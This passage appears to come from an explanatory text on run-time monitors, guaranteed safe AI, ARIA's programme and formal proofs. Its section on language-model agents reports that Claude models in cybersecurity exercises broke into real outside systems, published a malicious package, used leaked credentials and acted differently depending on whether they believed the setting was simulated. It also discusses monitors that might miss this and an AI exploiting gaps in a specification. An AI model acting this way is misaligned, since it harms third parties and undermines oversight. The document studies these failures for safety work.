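Engineers can also test a model's assumptions after deployment. A run-time monitor compares the robot's observations with the model's predictions and raises an alarm if they are no longer consistent.

Suppose the model gives a robot a 0.9 chance of getting through a doorway on each attempt, but a new carpet has lowered the chance to 0.7. The monitor can keep a likelihood ratio of 0.7 against 0.9, as in Wald's sequential test. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the monitor raises the alarm once the ratio exceeds 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. With the new carpet, the monitor takes about 33 attempts on average to raise the alarm, and about ten of them fail.

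That may be acceptable for a doorway, but not for serious accidents. Suppose the model predicts a crash on one run in 10,000, and the true rate is one in 1,000. Each crash multiplies the ratio by ten, and each safe run lowers it slightly, so the ratio cannot exceed 100 before the third crash. It is better to monitor conditions that make a crash more likely, such as a wet floor, worn brakes or a drop in sensor quality, although this works only for causes that somebody has thought of.

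A monitor also needs a useful response to trigger when it detects a problem. The STRANDS robots tried a list of recovery actions, such as waiting, reversing along their path or asking a person for help. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the robot had no further failure within a minute or a metre.

| Problem, 2015 deployments | Recovery attempts | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
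| No path found | 1,700 | 707 |
| Bumper pressed | 325 | 177 |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 |

A robot could fail many times before it recovered from a problem, so these numbers understate the share of problems the robots overcame. The researchers credit the recoveries with much of the increase in running time, because any of these problems could have ended a run. But the carpet results show that a robot can detect a problem and still fail to recover from it.

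Ammann describes a stricter design, in which a monitor switches from the main controller to a backup controller and the engineer certifies all three together. The main controller can then be a large neural network that nobody can verify on its own. The guarantee still depends on the monitor switching early enough and on the backup's model being right.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from robots with narrow tasks to powerful AI systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components:

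- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable behaviour
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in the world model

For the small robot, these are the MDP, the formula and the model checker. The proposal also allows a set of several world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody knows which is right. Under the proposal, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, be conservative, as interval MDPs are.

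The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme on this approach, which Dalrymple launched. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since cancelled a funding round for specialised machine-learning research and moved most of the £18 million set aside for it to mathematical tools. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI systems had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably soon exist anyway.

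The programme also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

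Its tools are still meant to cover physical systems. Ammann wants a common language for models that combine software, physical motion, random events and neural networks. Specifications would include probabilistic temporal-logic formulas, and certificates would include barrier functions and supermartingales.

### Objections and replies

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write an adequate world model for a general AI agent. A warehouse robot mostly affects shelves and nearby people, but an agent that sends messages, writes software and spends money affects people who then make their own decisions. A complete model would have to predict those decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

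*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to show that a world model learned from data is safe. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates and lead to unsafe decisions.

Searching for a controller makes this worse because the search tends to select candidates whose success probability the model overestimates. Suppose a model computes the correct probability for 999 of 1,000 candidates, none of which succeeds with probability above 0.9. The last candidate's route crosses a wall that is missing from the model, so its computed probability is 0.99 but its true probability is 0.2. The model's average error is less than 0.001, but a search for the highest computed probability will return the last candidate.

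Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. A model of a firewall, for example, has to cover the messages that can arrive but not the senders' intentions. The Singapore Consensus adds that guarantees can apply to some parts of a system, which leaves fewer parts for people to control actively.

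*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which agents would learn a predictive model and, at the same time, a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites work on learned models whose abstraction error can be measured. Measuring this error would help a verifier account for known inaccuracies, but measurements from familiar situations may be of little use for predicting the error in unfamiliar ones.

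The reply about incomplete models is convincing for narrow systems, but much less so for a general assistant whose users can ask it to do almost anything. ARIA's move towards software fits this distinction, because in software verification most of the model comes from the program itself, whereas someone has to measure or guess how people and physical objects behave.

Another objection is that nobody can write an adequate specification of harm, because people disagree about which risks are acceptable and much of what they care about is hard to express as a formula. Ammann accepts that specifications involve such choices, and the programme funds research on how affected people could deliberate about them and combine their preferences.

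A more modest specification, one of Ammann's examples, limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. This avoids blaming the system for accidents that would have happened anyway. If a patient has a 5% risk of complications without the system, the limit might be 5.1% with it. But the verifier then needs a good model of what happens both with and without the system, and somebody still has to define what counts as a complication.

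### Language-model agents

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models show how a false assumption about the environment can undermine a safety argument for a general agent. In several cybersecurity exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The models could reach the internet, although the prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed this mismatch to a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

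In four incidents, models gained access to other organisations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the incidents also revealed misbehaviour by the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

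These tests involved no probabilistic certificate. But if an engineer had modelled the exercise as an MDP with no internet connection, the calculated probability that the agent never affects an outside system would have been 1 for every possible agent, because no action in the model could reach such a system. A simple check before each run, such as trying to contact an outside address, would have exposed the false assumption that there was no connection.

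An engineer can also try to model the language model itself. With fixed settings, the probabilities of its next token (a word or part of a word) depend only on the preceding text, so the model is in principle a Markov chain whose states are texts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, so the engineer has to group them into a few states and estimate the transition probabilities from recorded runs.

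Suppose that at each step an agent finishes its task with probability 0.1, finds the permitted route blocked with probability 0.02, and otherwise continues. The probability that it finds the route blocked before it finishes is therefore 0.02 / (0.1 + 0.02) = 1/6. If it then breaks the rules with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops, it breaks them on 5% of runs.

The 0.3 in this example is roughly the rate of severely harmful actions that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in an exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. The rate for Claude Mythos 5 was about 0.8, which would raise the result from 5% to 13%. A guarantee for one version of a model therefore does not automatically apply to another, even when the versions share a name.

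Anthropic's experiments also show why such a small chain may be wrong. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding text, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The agent's judgement evidently depended on its earlier reasoning as well as what it had just seen. Lahijanian and colleagues solved a similar problem with their robot by adding the previous region to each state, but for a language model the relevant history may be thousands of words long.

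Test results may also fail to predict behaviour outside the tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results imply for real systems. More test runs would reduce the statistical error but would not show whether an agent acts differently when it believes the consequences are real.

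Monitoring also helps if the monitor doesn't repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that independently checks where network traffic goes would not depend on the agent's assumptions about its environment.

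### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about large systems have taken so much expert work that few organisations could afford them. AI could greatly reduce this cost. A small, trusted program can check each proof, as with a model checker's certificates, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, including those that tests would miss.

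*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, asks whether AI can now extend such proofs to critical industrial software at a useful speed. The funded teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves. Proofs that take less work would also help with autonomous systems, because engineers could verify more of the connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs, and could produce new certificates whenever a controller changes.

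Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification or the model more accurate. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on these two parts as AI takes over the proving, and the programme is developing ways for people to inspect them. In the IronFleet example, if an engineer asked an AI to make the server faster while keeping its proof valid, the AI could remove the filtering of duplicate requests, which the specification does not require, and still pass verification. The harder an AI works to improve something the specification does not mention, such as speed, the more likely it is to find such a gap.

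AI can also help find gaps by suggesting unusual cases, looking for hidden assumptions, or deliberately breaking a program to see whether the specification detects the fault. A person or a sensor has to check facts about the world, such as whether a floor is slippery or a test machine is connected to the internet.
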